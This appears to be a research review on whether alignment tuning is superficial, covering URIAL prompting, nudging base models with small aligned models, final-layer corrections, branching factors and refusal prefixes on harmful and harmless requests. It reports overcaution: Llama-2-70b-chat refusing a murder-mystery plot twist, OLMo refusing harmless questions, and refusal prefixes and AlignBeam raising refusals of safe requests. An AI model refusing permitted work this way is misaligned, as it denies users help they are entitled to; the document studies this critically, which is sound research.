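With URIAL, two of the three base models beat their aligned versions on average, but only by small margins. When people compared answers to 100 of the instructions, they rated them a tie 71% of the time for Mistral and 75% for Llama-2-70b. Otherwise, they preferred the base model with URIAL about twice as often as the aligned model.

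The style of the examples seems to matter more than their subject. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18. When the researchers instead gave it the examples most similar to each question from a set of 800,000 answered instructions, it averaged 3.72, still well below its 4.33 with URIAL. Part of URIAL's advantage may come from its description of the assistant, since the other two prompts had none. The exact examples hardly mattered, at least for Mistral, which scored 4.64 with a different set of three. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.62 with only the example about renewable energy.

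These scores partly reflect the prompt's style, since its examples are orderly and friendly and the graders scored clarity and engagement. A base model can also score higher because the tuned model it is compared with has faults. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b-Instruct said no, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery, saying that such stories might cause distress. In cases like these, the base model did better than one particular tuned model, which leaves open how it compares with a well-tuned one.

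Lin and colleagues are more cautious about URIAL than their title suggests. They found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics. They write that these tasks, and acting as an agent, may still require tuning.

### How nudging decides where to step in

Fei and colleagues turned the token comparison into a method in 2024. The comparison requires the large aligned model's answer, which someone trying to avoid training that model does not have. They therefore used the base model's uncertainty to predict where the two models would disagree. On maths problems, when Llama-2-70b gave its most likely token a probability below 10%, its aligned version ranked a different token first over 90% of the time. Flagging every position where that probability was below 50% caught more than 80% of the shifted positions and flagged only 11% of all positions.

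They also needed a source for the words, so they checked how often the large aligned model's choice at the shifted positions was among the top three choices of a much smaller aligned model from the same family. For Llama-2 and Gemma-2, Google's open family, this happened 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the task. For OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, it happened only 38% to 47% of the time, so the small OLMo model was a poor stand-in for the large one.

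The small model inserts whole words because, when it supplied only the token "Sure", the base model tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. If the base model repeats a stretch of more than 16 tokens, the program discards the repeated text and switches to the small model.

The small model also determines where the answer ends, which affects the scores. In one example, Llama-2-70b answers a question about slices of apple and then writes the question out again. For maths tests, the scoring program takes the last number in the response, so a base model can solve a problem, continue into another and be marked wrong. Some of the improvement from nudging therefore comes from ending the answer in the right place, and the base models' unaided scores understate what they can do.

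### Benchmark results

Fei and colleagues ran 11 standard tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, with up to 1,000 questions from each. The instruction was always to answer "by walking through the reasoning steps". These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Family (large base, small aligned) | Large base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudged pair | Large aligned |
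|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b, 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27b, 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7b, 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In all three families, the nudged pair beat both of its members by a wide margin, so neither model alone accounts for the pair's performance. More strikingly, it also roughly matched the large aligned model, even though the pair's large base model had not been trained to follow instructions.

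However, each of the two small leads over the large aligned model depends on a single test. One test asks how a coin ends up after several people either flip it or leave it alone. The large aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models tend to reply that there is a 50% chance either way, and score badly. Without this test, Llama-2-70b-chat averages 58.6% and the nudged pair 57.9%. OLMo's lead comes from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which the pair scored 71.1% and the large aligned model 32.8%. Without MultiArith, the aligned model is ahead by two points.

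Inserted words made up about 10% of the text on most tests, and about 5% for Gemma-2. Fei and colleagues stress that with this 5%, the nudged model reaches 93% of the large aligned model's performance. The small model alone reaches about 75% of it, which is a fairer starting point than the base model's 12.4% average. Most insertions were formatting marks or connecting words such as "Great", "1." and "Here", but counting words doesn't show how much of the answer they determine.

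The most striking result came from a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27b, the base model, solved 6.7% of these puzzles, and the small aligned model solved 4.7%. Together they solved 86%, slightly more than the large aligned model's 82%. An obvious reading is that the base model could pick out letters but did not give a usable answer, and that the small model supplied the procedure it lacked.

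Such low scores can be misleading, though, because the test counts only exact matches. Llama-3-70b-instruct, a newer aligned model, scored 2.7% on the same puzzle because it wrote the letters as capitals, and 94% when the researchers ignored case. A score near zero may therefore reflect how a model formats its answers, and a large jump may partly reflect a change in formatting. Nudging did not help OLMo, whose base model, two aligned models and nudged pair all scored exactly zero.

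In a control experiment, averaging the two models' probabilities at every token worked less well than nudging, which uses the small model only where the base model is uncertain. On 200 questions from each test, Gemma-2 scored 65.9% with averaging and 70.9% with nudging. Llama-2 scored ten points lower with averaging than with nudging.

### Nudging compared with a fixed prompt

Fei and colleagues also gave the same base models the URIAL prompt. On the 11 tests, it averaged 46.6% for Llama-2, 59.8% for Gemma-2 and 16.2% for OLMo, 10 to 25 points below nudging. (The paper's summary table lists 47.6% for Llama-2, but the individual scores average 46.6%.) On everyday instructions, however, GPT-4o graded URIAL's answers higher than nudging's for Llama-2 (4.39 against 4.24) and marginally higher for Gemma-2, while OLMo did about equally well with either method.

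The URIAL prompt did better on some benchmarks than its average suggests. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, Llama-2-70b scored 63.9% with URIAL, while nudging and the large aligned model both scored 57.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it scored 47.3% with URIAL, close to the aligned model's 48.5% and far above its own 10% without help. URIAL contains no mathematics and no question-specific words from an aligned model, so these results are stronger evidence about the base model than nudging can give. By the working criteria set out earlier, they suggest that the knowledge and much of the arithmetic were present in Llama-2-70b before alignment tuning.

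URIAL failed elsewhere because one prompt had to serve every task. With that prompt, Llama-2-70b solved 9.2% of the coin problems and 8.7% of the last-letter puzzles. OLMo mistook harmless questions for dangerous ones and refused to answer, apparently because it applied the prompt's example of a refusal far too widely. These refusals brought its score on the coin problems to zero.

### Making either model larger

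If alignment tuning supplies only style, a larger nudging model should add little and a larger base model should add a lot. Fei and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2 models of several sizes on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of science questions. The smallest aligned model nudged about as well as the larger ones, while a larger base model improved results substantially. They take this as further evidence that core abilities come from pre-training and that alignment adds only minor ones.

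Their experiments across families complicate that conclusion. With Gemma-2-27b as the base model throughout, three different small models did the nudging:

| Nudging model | Its own GSM8K score | Nudged GSM8K | Nudged MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1 | 43.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 66.8 |

On MMLU the choice of nudging model hardly matters, as expected if the facts come from the base model. On GSM8K it makes a 31-point difference, and the better the small model is at maths, the better the pair does. Gemma-2-2b-it is also from the same family as the base model, so similar training may explain some of its advantage. A small nudging model seems to be enough within Gemma-2, whose smallest aligned model is already good at school maths, but this may not hold for small models in general.

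Nudging with Llama-2-7b-chat, a weak aligned model from an older family, still raised a Gemma-2 base model's score on GSM8K from 6.7% to 65.3%. That is well above the 48.5% scored by the largest aligned Llama-2 model, but below the 85.4% scored by Gemma-2's own large aligned model.

### How much of alignment is superficial?

Prompts and nudging can show that alignment tuning is partly a matter of style, but not how large that part is. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure it. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer, a matrix W, converts this list into a score for each token. The researchers kept the base model's inner layers f fixed and added a correction ΔW to the final layer, so that the scores became

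(W + ΔW) f(x)

They trained ΔW to minimise the KL divergence between the aligned model's predictions and the corrected base model's. They called whatever the correction could reproduce "superficial knowledge", because the correction affects only the final choice of token, not the processing that relates words to one another.

The corrected Llama-2 models matched the aligned ones on tests of toxic and harmful output. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, the correction recovered 78% of the gain from alignment tuning on average, and on GSM8K 58%. Those averages cover the two sizes of Llama-2. The GSM8K results for all four models, in percent, show how much the share varies:

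| Model | Base | With URIAL | Corrected final layer | Aligned | Share of gain recovered by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53 |
| Llama-2-13b | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62 |
| Mistral-7b | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25 |
| Qwen-3b | 63.8 | not reported | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38 |

For Mistral, three-quarters of the improvement in maths lay beyond the final layer. URIAL does much worse in the same table than it did in GPT-4's scores. It barely improved Mistral's maths and left it at 45% on TruthfulQA, compared with 75% for the aligned model. On Qwen, Alibaba's model family, URIAL failed altogether because the model often ended its answer immediately. Chen and colleagues used a later version of Mistral than Lin and colleagues did, but the kind of test probably matters more, because URIAL will raise scores from a grader who rewards clear, friendly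 answers but may not raise them when a program checks the final number.

A prompt can also stand in for alignment tuning far better in a large base model than in a small one. On GSM8K, URIAL recovered 6% of the gain from tuning for Llama-2-7b and 43% for Llama-2-13b. Fei and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-70b work out to 97%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and samples of questions, but the trend is steep and agrees with what Askell and colleagues saw in 2021.

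In one example from the maths test, correcting the final layer fixed the base model's setup of the problem but not its addition. A customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model adds the prices per dozen, ignores how many dozen she bought and gets $203. With the corrected final layer, it works out the three costs correctly but adds them up to $894. The aligned model gives the right total, $694. Given the same text up to the first digit of the total, the base model favoured 8 and the aligned model favoured 6. Counting tokens would show only one difference in a long answer, and if the base model ranked 6 second, Lin and colleagues would class the position as marginal.

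Like Lin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found the largest differences between base and aligned models in roughly the first ten tokens. The correction removed almost all of the difference there, but the smaller differences later in the answer were harder to remove. This suggests that although the effects of alignment tuning fade as an answer goes on, the later changes are deeper than those in the opening.

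The study may overstate or understate how much of alignment tuning is "superficial". Llama-2-7b's final layer contains about 131 million weights (32,000 vocabulary tokens times 4,096 numbers per position), which gives it far more capacity than a prompt. The researchers also trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing, including 1,000 maths problems. It could have learned things specific to those tasks, which would make the superficial share look too large. Conversely, a failure of the final layer doesn't prove that alignment tuning taught something new. The base model might have added up the pastries correctly after a different prefix or on a second attempt. The method measures how much of the change one layer can imitate, which is related to what the base model could already do but isn't a direct measure of it.

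The team also found that a correction trained on one model can improve another. They trained a version on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, using the scores of the base model's most likely tokens as input, and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 23% to 55%. Like nudging, this method uses a small model's alignment to improve a larger model. On GSM8K, it did no better than URIAL, which raised the same model's accuracy to 17.7% without training.

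### Harder instructions and newer models

Nudging can also make a base model worse. Fei and colleagues give the example of a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Without nudging, Llama-2-70b attempts this with a repetitive string that includes "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling". With nudging, it introduces the sentence but then writes "You are a helpful assistant", copied from its own prompt. The small model's words lead the base model into an ordinary sentence, after which it can't get back to following the instruction. The OLMo base model was uncertain at every token, so the small model wrote the entire answer, which was also wrong. The researchers leave open how well nudging handles instructions with several parts or questions about long documents.

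A more general limit appeared when they tried Llama-3, which Meta released in 2024. Nudging improved the 70-billion-parameter base model on most tests, as before. On many of them, however, the nudged pair did worse than the small aligned model, with 8 billion parameters, did on its own:

| Test | Large base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudged pair | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
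| SVAMP (maths problems in words) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |

The large base model still helped slightly with general knowledge, but it held the small aligned model back in maths. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's training of the aligned versions, which included a stage meant to improve maths, coding and reasoning as well as the ability to follow instructions. They cite Meta's own results on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the small aligned model solved 51.9% without examples and the large base model solved 41.4% with a few worked examples in its prompt.

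Most of the evidence that a nudged base model can replace an aligned one thus comes from families whose alignment tuning did relatively little for their maths. OLMo's tuning did harm, since its large aligned model scored lower than the base model on both GSM8K and MultiArith. Llama-3's tuning helped so much that an aligned model almost nine times smaller outscored the base model, and inserting words where the base model was uncertain did not close the gap. The gap doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability, because a different prefix might have brought out more of it. But it does mean that results from Llama-2 are a poor guide to models whose developers also use alignment tuning to teach mathematics.

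## Does nudging make a base model as predictable as an aligned one?

A nudged base model becomes more predictable, but the main experiment on this question doesn't show how close it comes to an aligned one. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, Yang (2026) measured how many ways a model could plausibly continue its answers without alignment tuning, with it, and with nudging. Yang's explanation, which builds on the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a base model already contains predictable paths and alignment tuning steers it onto them by changing a few words near the start of an answer.

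### The branching factor

A model writing an answer moves down a tree, with a choice of branches at every token. Most branches are so unlikely that they hardly matter, so Yang counts an effective number of them. If H is the entropy of a whole answer of N tokens, in natural logarithms, then exp(H) is the number of equally likely answers that would leave the same uncertainty. A tree with B branches at every step has Bᴺ endpoints. Setting the two numbers equal gives the branching factor:

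B = exp(H/N)

This is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, and it equals 1 when the model can write only one answer. When entropy is measured in bits, the base is 2 instead of e, so the 1.7 bits of uncertainty in the Superman example correspond to a factor of about 3.2 at that step.

Small differences per token become large over a whole answer. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives 12⁵, or about 249,000, effective continuations, while a factor of 1.2 gives about 2.5.

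The factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in an answer the model has choices. Yang gives the example of two models that write two-token answers. One chooses between two tokens at each step, while the other chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both can write four answers, and both have a factor of 2. The effect is stronger in longer answers. If a model picks one of 1,000 equally likely openings and then has only one way to continue, its 200-token answers have a factor of about 1.035, but they could still be very different from one another.

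### How Yang estimates it

There are too many possible answers to list, so Yang works from samples. For each prompt, the model writes 50 answers at temperature 1, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. The calculation ignores the unlikely tokens this excludes. For short answers, Yang computes the entropy at each step and takes the average.

Computing the entropy directly is slow for long answers because each step requires a sum over the vocabulary. The program instead averages −ln p(t), where p(t) is the probability of the token the model chose. At each step, the expected value of −ln p(t) equals the entropy. The differences between the two are therefore zero on average and uncorrelated from one step to the next, so the variance of their average over N tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In Yang's tests, the estimate became stable enough to use within roughly 20 tokens.

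The estimates are probably too low because a small sample misses rare answers, and they kept rising as Yang increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. The factor also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so only comparisons between models in the same family are reliable.

### How much alignment tuning narrows the choice

Yang compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on several tasks, including multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, and writing on a topic without using banned words. The base models typically had two to five times as many plausible tokens per step. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, where it could reach tenfold, with about 12 plausible tokens for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. Alignment tuning affected this number more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

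Some of this gap may come from the prompts. Yang gave the aligned models their official chat templates, which mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. A base model given only the question could continue it as more kinds of document.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reported a difference in the same direction, with a mean entropy per token of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its aligned version. The base model therefore has about 1.7 times as many effective choices if entropy was measured in nats (natural logarithms), or 1.4 times as many if it was measured in bits. Both ratios are below Yang's usual range. The paper concludes that low entropy makes the aligned model incapable of writing answers that differ in meaning. This doesn't follow, as the example of the model with 1,000 openings and a factor of 1.03 shows.

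### The nudging test

Yang repeated the nudging experiment with newer models to test whether the narrow paths were already in the base model. The base model Llama-3-70B generated the answers, and a small aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word wherever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. The questions came from MMLU and Just-Eval-Instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions on which Lin and colleagues had tested URIAL.

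The branching factor fell quickly on Just-Eval-Instruct and more slowly on MMLU, though Yang still calls the MMLU reduction significant. Most insertions came early in the answer, after which the base model's uncertainty was seldom high enough to trigger another. Yang concludes that the results support the hypothesis that alignment tuning selects predictable paths that pre-training had already created.

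Yang plots these results as curves and gives no numbers for the size of the drop, so it is hard to say how much of the gap nudging closed. The aligned model on the plot is the small one that did the nudging, so even if its curve met the curve for nudging, that would not show that the 70-billion-parameter base model had become as predictable as its own aligned version.

Yang used a small nudging model to separate the effect of the words' style from the skill of the model supplying them. That separation is doubtful for Llama-3, because the small aligned model outscored the large base model on MMLU in tests by Fei and colleagues.

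Nudging could also lower the measured branching factor without changing any of the base model's predictions, because it hands the uncertain positions to another model. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 0.2 at 90% of positions and 3 at the other 10%. Its average entropy is 0.48, which gives a branching factor of 1.62. If an aligned model takes over the uncertain positions, and its entropy of 0.2 replaces the base model's in the average, the branching factor drops to 1.22 even though the base model is as uncertain as before.

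How much this affects Yang's curves depends on which model's probabilities they use for the inserted words. Leaving those words out would not solve the problem, because the base model was, by design, confident at the remaining positions. A better test would stop nudging after, say, ten words and let the base model finish the answer alone.

### Answers narrow by themselves

If the factor drops after a prefix, part of the drop might have happened anyway. In Yang's experiments, both base and aligned models usually became more predictable as they wrote, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Yang calls this self-narrowing. As the text grows, it tends to leave fewer plausible next steps. The factor can rise for a while, but the overall trend is downward.

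A fair test therefore compares nudged and un-nudged text at the same position. If a base model's factor would fall from 6 to 3 by the fiftieth token without nudging, then a factor of 3 at that point in a nudged answer shows no effect from nudging. Yang's plot includes the un-nudged base model at each position, so readers can make this comparison by eye.

Length causes a similar problem in comparisons of whole answers, because longer answers include more of the predictable later text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares the diversity of OLMo-2-7B's answers at four stages of training, cuts all the answers to a given prompt to the same length before scoring them. Yang also controlled for length when comparing ordinary aligned models with models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models had lower factors at every length, including the shortest, so their long answers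 don't fully explain their low averages.

To separate self-narrowing from alignment, Yang ran an experiment on three pairs of base and aligned models:

1. The model writes an answer normally, and Yang records the branching factor at each position.
2. In a second run, Yang replaces the first 30 or 60 tokens of the answer with the same number of tokens drawn at random from outside the model.
3. The model continues from there, and Yang compares the two runs at the same positions.

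The random tokens raised the factor sharply. It generally fell again as the model kept writing, in both base and aligned models. In the aligned models, it stayed in a much lower range and fell faster. The curve for the aligned version of Qwen3-4B was harder to interpret because its factor stayed between only about 1.1 and 1.4, and Yang treats it with caution.

The experiment controls for position because both runs have the same number of tokens before each position. It rules out the idea that any supplied text immediately makes a model more predictable. But the factor fell even after a prefix of pure noise, which contains nothing of an assistant's style, so a downward curve after a prefix is poor evidence that the prefix opened a path that alignment tuning uses. The evidence has to come from how much lower the curve is than it would have been otherwise.

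Readable text can raise the factor too. In another of Yang's experiments, a model receives a task, the current situation and a partial plan, followed by a message about what has just happened. In one scenario, a warehouse robot is carrying a fragile package through a corridor. In the control message, the robot has reached the corridor and the package is stable; in the adverse one, a cart is blocking the way and the robot's grip has become unsteady. Adverse messages raised the factor relative to control messages, as did random characters in the same place, and the effect was smallest in the most heavily aligned models. Yang's explanation is that text raises the factor when the model had assigned it a low probability.

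This suggests another explanation for why nudging works: the inserted words may help because they fit the question and make the rest of the document easier to predict. Many openings could do this. For example, an assistant's greeting and the first line of an encyclopedia article both make it clear that an answer is coming.

### The missing control

Random tokens are neither fluent nor in an assistant's style, so they differ from "Sure, I'd be happy to explain" in two ways. To tell which difference matters, researchers need a fluent prefix in another style that is the same length and equally relevant to the question. For a question about tides, the control might open like an encyclopedia ("Tides are the regular rise and fall of") or like a sailor's letter to his sister. The base model would then continue from each prefix on its own, and researchers would measure its branching factor over the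 same positions.

If the factor fell as far after the encyclopedia opening as after the assistant's, the narrowing would be a general effect of a clear opening and would tell us little about alignment tuning. If it fell much further after the assistant's opening, that would be real evidence for Yang's hypothesis. A further control for nudging proper is to have the base version of the small model supply the words. Any drop that remained would come from using a second model at the uncertain positions, regardless of how that model was trained.

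The same experiment could also use several aligned-style openings, such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Great question", to check that the result survives rewording.

### Predictable text need not be aligned text

If those controls came out in Yang's favour, they would show that an assistant's opening leads a base model to unusually predictable text, but that text could still be bad. A base model that has written "Who created Batman?" ten times in a row is almost certain to write it again, so its branching factor is close to 1. The same is true when it reproduces a standard software licence or any other passage it has memorised. Every base model contains a vast number of predictable paths, so the claim that it contains some is nearly trivial. The debate depends on whether the path after the prefix leads to suitable answers in the right cases.

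Yang's argument here relies partly on the finding that nudging also improves scores. Llama-3 offers only limited support for this, because the nudged pair that Fei and colleagues tested on MMLU scored only slightly above the small aligned model alone and well below the large aligned model. A nudged model can therefore be confident and still give worse answers than its aligned version. Measuring the KL divergence between the nudged base model and the large aligned model on the same text would be a more direct check.

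Yang also tested whether a low branching factor reflects commitment to a particular line of reasoning, using a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to reason at length. Yang cut off the model's answer at either the 25th or the 200th token and sampled a new continuation from there. Accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, fell by about 5% when the new continuation began at the 25th token and by roughly another 25% when it began at the 200th. The model's branching factor was 1.29 at the 25th token and 1.24 at the 200th, compared with 1.77 at the first. Yang infers that the model commits to one line of reasoning, so late departures from it tend to produce wrong answers.

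This result is puzzling because, by the chain rule, a model that writes 200 tokens and then samples the rest from its own probabilities is generating text as it normally does. A single new ending should therefore be right as often as the original. Voting would be somewhat less accurate, because endings that share a beginning tend to share its mistakes. The rest of the drop presumably comes from how Yang chose the replacements, which the dissertation describes as forcing the model onto unlikely sequences. If so, the experiment shows that unlikely endings are often bad, which is useful for anyone trying to get varied answers from a model, but it isn't evidence about whether alignment tuning created the path or found an existing one.

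### Worked examples in place of nudging

Another experiment in the dissertation may be better evidence for Yang's view, because no aligned model contributes to the base model's answer. Yang gave base and aligned models 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. The branching factors below come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 90%. The last column gives accuracy at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy when the model answers each question once.

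| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Accuracy with full sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 78.0 | 27.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5 | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 54.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0 | 31.5 | 50.5 |

The two large models are almost equally predictable and accurate. Taken at face value, this means five examples and a low temperature can bring a large base model very close to its aligned version, at least on multiple-choice science questions.

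Yang warns, however, that a low temperature shrinks the factor and makes direct comparison harder. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling with a 90% threshold keeps both tokens, and the factor is 1.65. At 0.6, the first token's share rises to 91%, so nucleus sampling discards the second and the factor falls to 1. The factor would also be 1 for a model that originally gave the first token 99%, so it no longer distinguishes the two models.

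The remaining difference, 1.31 against 1.28, is also larger than it looks. It is unlikely to be noise, because Yang found that repeated estimates varied by only about 0.01. Over a 200-token answer, it compounds to a hundredfold difference in the effective number of answers, which may help explain why the base model's accuracy varied so much more from one sample to the next.

With full sampling, the large base model lost 14.5 points of accuracy and the aligned model only 2.6. The base model's likeliest continuations were evidently good, but it also gave a fair amount of probability to bad ones, which the low temperature had filtered out. For these questions, much of what alignment tuning did for the large model resembles what a user can do by lowering the temperature. The base and aligned 8-billion-parameter models differ more. The aligned one was nine points ahead even at the low temperature,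 so filtering out unlikely tokens was not enough to close the gap.

### Which stage of training does the narrowing?

If alignment tuning only moved a model onto paths it already had, one might expect most of the narrowing to come from supervised fine-tuning, which introduces the assistant's format. Few developers release the intermediate versions needed to check this, but the Allen Institute did for OLMo-2. Yang measured the branching factor on a story-writing task after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

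| Model | Reduction from supervised fine-tuning | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Most of the narrowing came from supervised fine-tuning in the smaller model and from DPO in the larger one. In a separate pipeline that used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 and then to 2.17, with 90% of the drop in the first step. Yang concludes that each stage's contribution depends on the training recipe and model size.

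*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the answers themselves. It follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct kept much of its diversity until DPO. The study suggests that the breadth of the fine-tuning data explains the difference. Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove, and on three maths and coding tasks DPO made its answers slightly more diverse.

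These results fit poorly with the idea that a model learns an assistant's opening and everything else follows. Two models that have learned the format can still differ in how much variety they have lost, depending on their data and on which answers the developers preferred. The results don't refute Yang's hypothesis, because preference training could still work by selecting among paths the base model already has. But that selection would have to involve more than a few stylistic words at the start.

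The study's reinforcement learning results also give a reason not to treat predictability as a single quantity. On most tasks, this stage made the Think model's answers more diverse in meaning but more uniform in wording. A measure that counts tokens, such as the branching factor, could therefore rate the model as narrower even though its answers varied more in meaning.

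## Does a refusal prefix make a base model safe?

A base model that begins its answer with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, so a refusal prefix greatly reduces harmful answers. But it also makes the model refuse harmless requests, because the experimenter has already chosen refusal for it. Tests with neutral openings or none at all give better evidence, and in these some base models refuse dangerous requests far more often than harmless ones, though less reliably than aligned models do.

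### The refusal-prefix experiment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, started from a habit of aligned models. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers then put openings like these at the start of the base models' answers and asked GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. These are the percentages it judged harmful:

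| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without any prefix, the aligned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma to 2.1%. By this measure, the five-word prefix made the base models about as safe as the aligned ones.

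The rate depends on how much of the refusal the opening contains. Extending "I apologize" to "I apologize, but I cannot" cut Llama-2's rate from 14.4% to 2.1%. The shorter opening could lead to many kinds of sentence, including an apology for a short answer, while the longer one leaves the model little to do except finish the refusal.

Qi and colleagues point out that people who begin a refusal seldom go on to do what was asked, and that a model should learn this pattern in pre-training. They were concerned that alignment tuning could use the pattern as a shortcut, by making refusal openings more likely and changing little else. They did not conclude that base models are already safe.

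Qi and colleagues looked for signs of this shortcut by measuring the KL divergence between base and aligned models at each token of harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, the same pattern that Lin and colleagues found in ordinary answers. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Preference training scores answers the model writes, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

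But a change confined to the first few tokens can still matter. An aligned model has to choose between opening with "I cannot" and "Sure" based only on the request. The prefix experiment supplies the opening, so it skips the step where a model would have to distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one.

### Why fewer harmful answers can mislead

All 330 requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

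The earlier experiment also measured harm, which isn't the same as refusal. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection to the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Only 17.5% of the answers contained a standard refusal phrase, yet an automated judge rated 52.5% as not harmful. The researchers attribute much of the difference to incoherent or repetitive text, which is harmless without being a refusal. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 judged 31.4% of Llama-2's answers not harmful when the model had no prefix, and some of those answers may also have been incoherent or repetitive.

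Chawla and colleagues also tested a fixed refusal on harmless requests. They started every answer from Llama-3.1-8B with "I cannot comply with that request because" and counted the answers that contained refusal phrases:

| Requests | No opening (%) | Refusal opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 harmful) | 17.5 | 97.7 |
| JailbreakBench (100 harmless) | 10.0 | 29.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (855 harmless but suspicious-looking) | 11.0 | 23.7 |

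The refusal prefix roughly doubled or tripled refusals of harmless requests, and the true effect is probably larger. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which is part of the prefix. They presumably searched only the text after the prefix, because otherwise every answer would have matched. That search would miss an answer that continued "the file is too large", even though the user would have received a refusal.

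The list of phrases also includes "illegal" and "harmful". A base model that finishes the sentence with "it is illegal" for dangerous requests but gives other reasons for harmless ones would produce a large gap between the two rates. Part of the difference between 97.7% and 29.0% may therefore reflect the model's reasons, not whether it refuses. That would be modest evidence of judgement, since the opening is the same for every request and doesn't supply the reason.

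The team's main interest was AlignBeam, their method for making a model safer without training it. A small aligned model influences the first few tokens of the answer (six in this test), and a judge model then picks the safest of three candidates. This resembles nudging confined to the opening, except that AlignBeam blends the two models' probabilities. With AlignBeam, Llama-3.1-8B refused 26.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests and 22.3% of those from OR-Bench-Hard, only slightly less than with the fixed refusal. Chawla and colleagues blame the small aligned model, which itself refuses too readily. An opening that depends on the request can therefore still cause unnecessary refusals if the model choosing it tends to refuse harmless requests.

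### A test with safe and unsafe prompts

Wang and colleagues used a fairer test, XSTest, on the base model Olmo-3-7B. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones worded to resemble unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The researchers put each prompt in a plain template with user and assistant labels and sampled eight answers per prompt. A classifier then labelled whether each answer refused and whether it contained harmful content.

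The results below are percentages, except for the gap, which is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones. The last column covers unsafe prompts only.

| Opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap (points) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 10.3 | 0.1 |
| Full stop, paragraph break, "Okay" | 81.9 | 4.2 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
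| Space, "Okay," | 38.3 | 9.2 | 29.1 | 42.4 |
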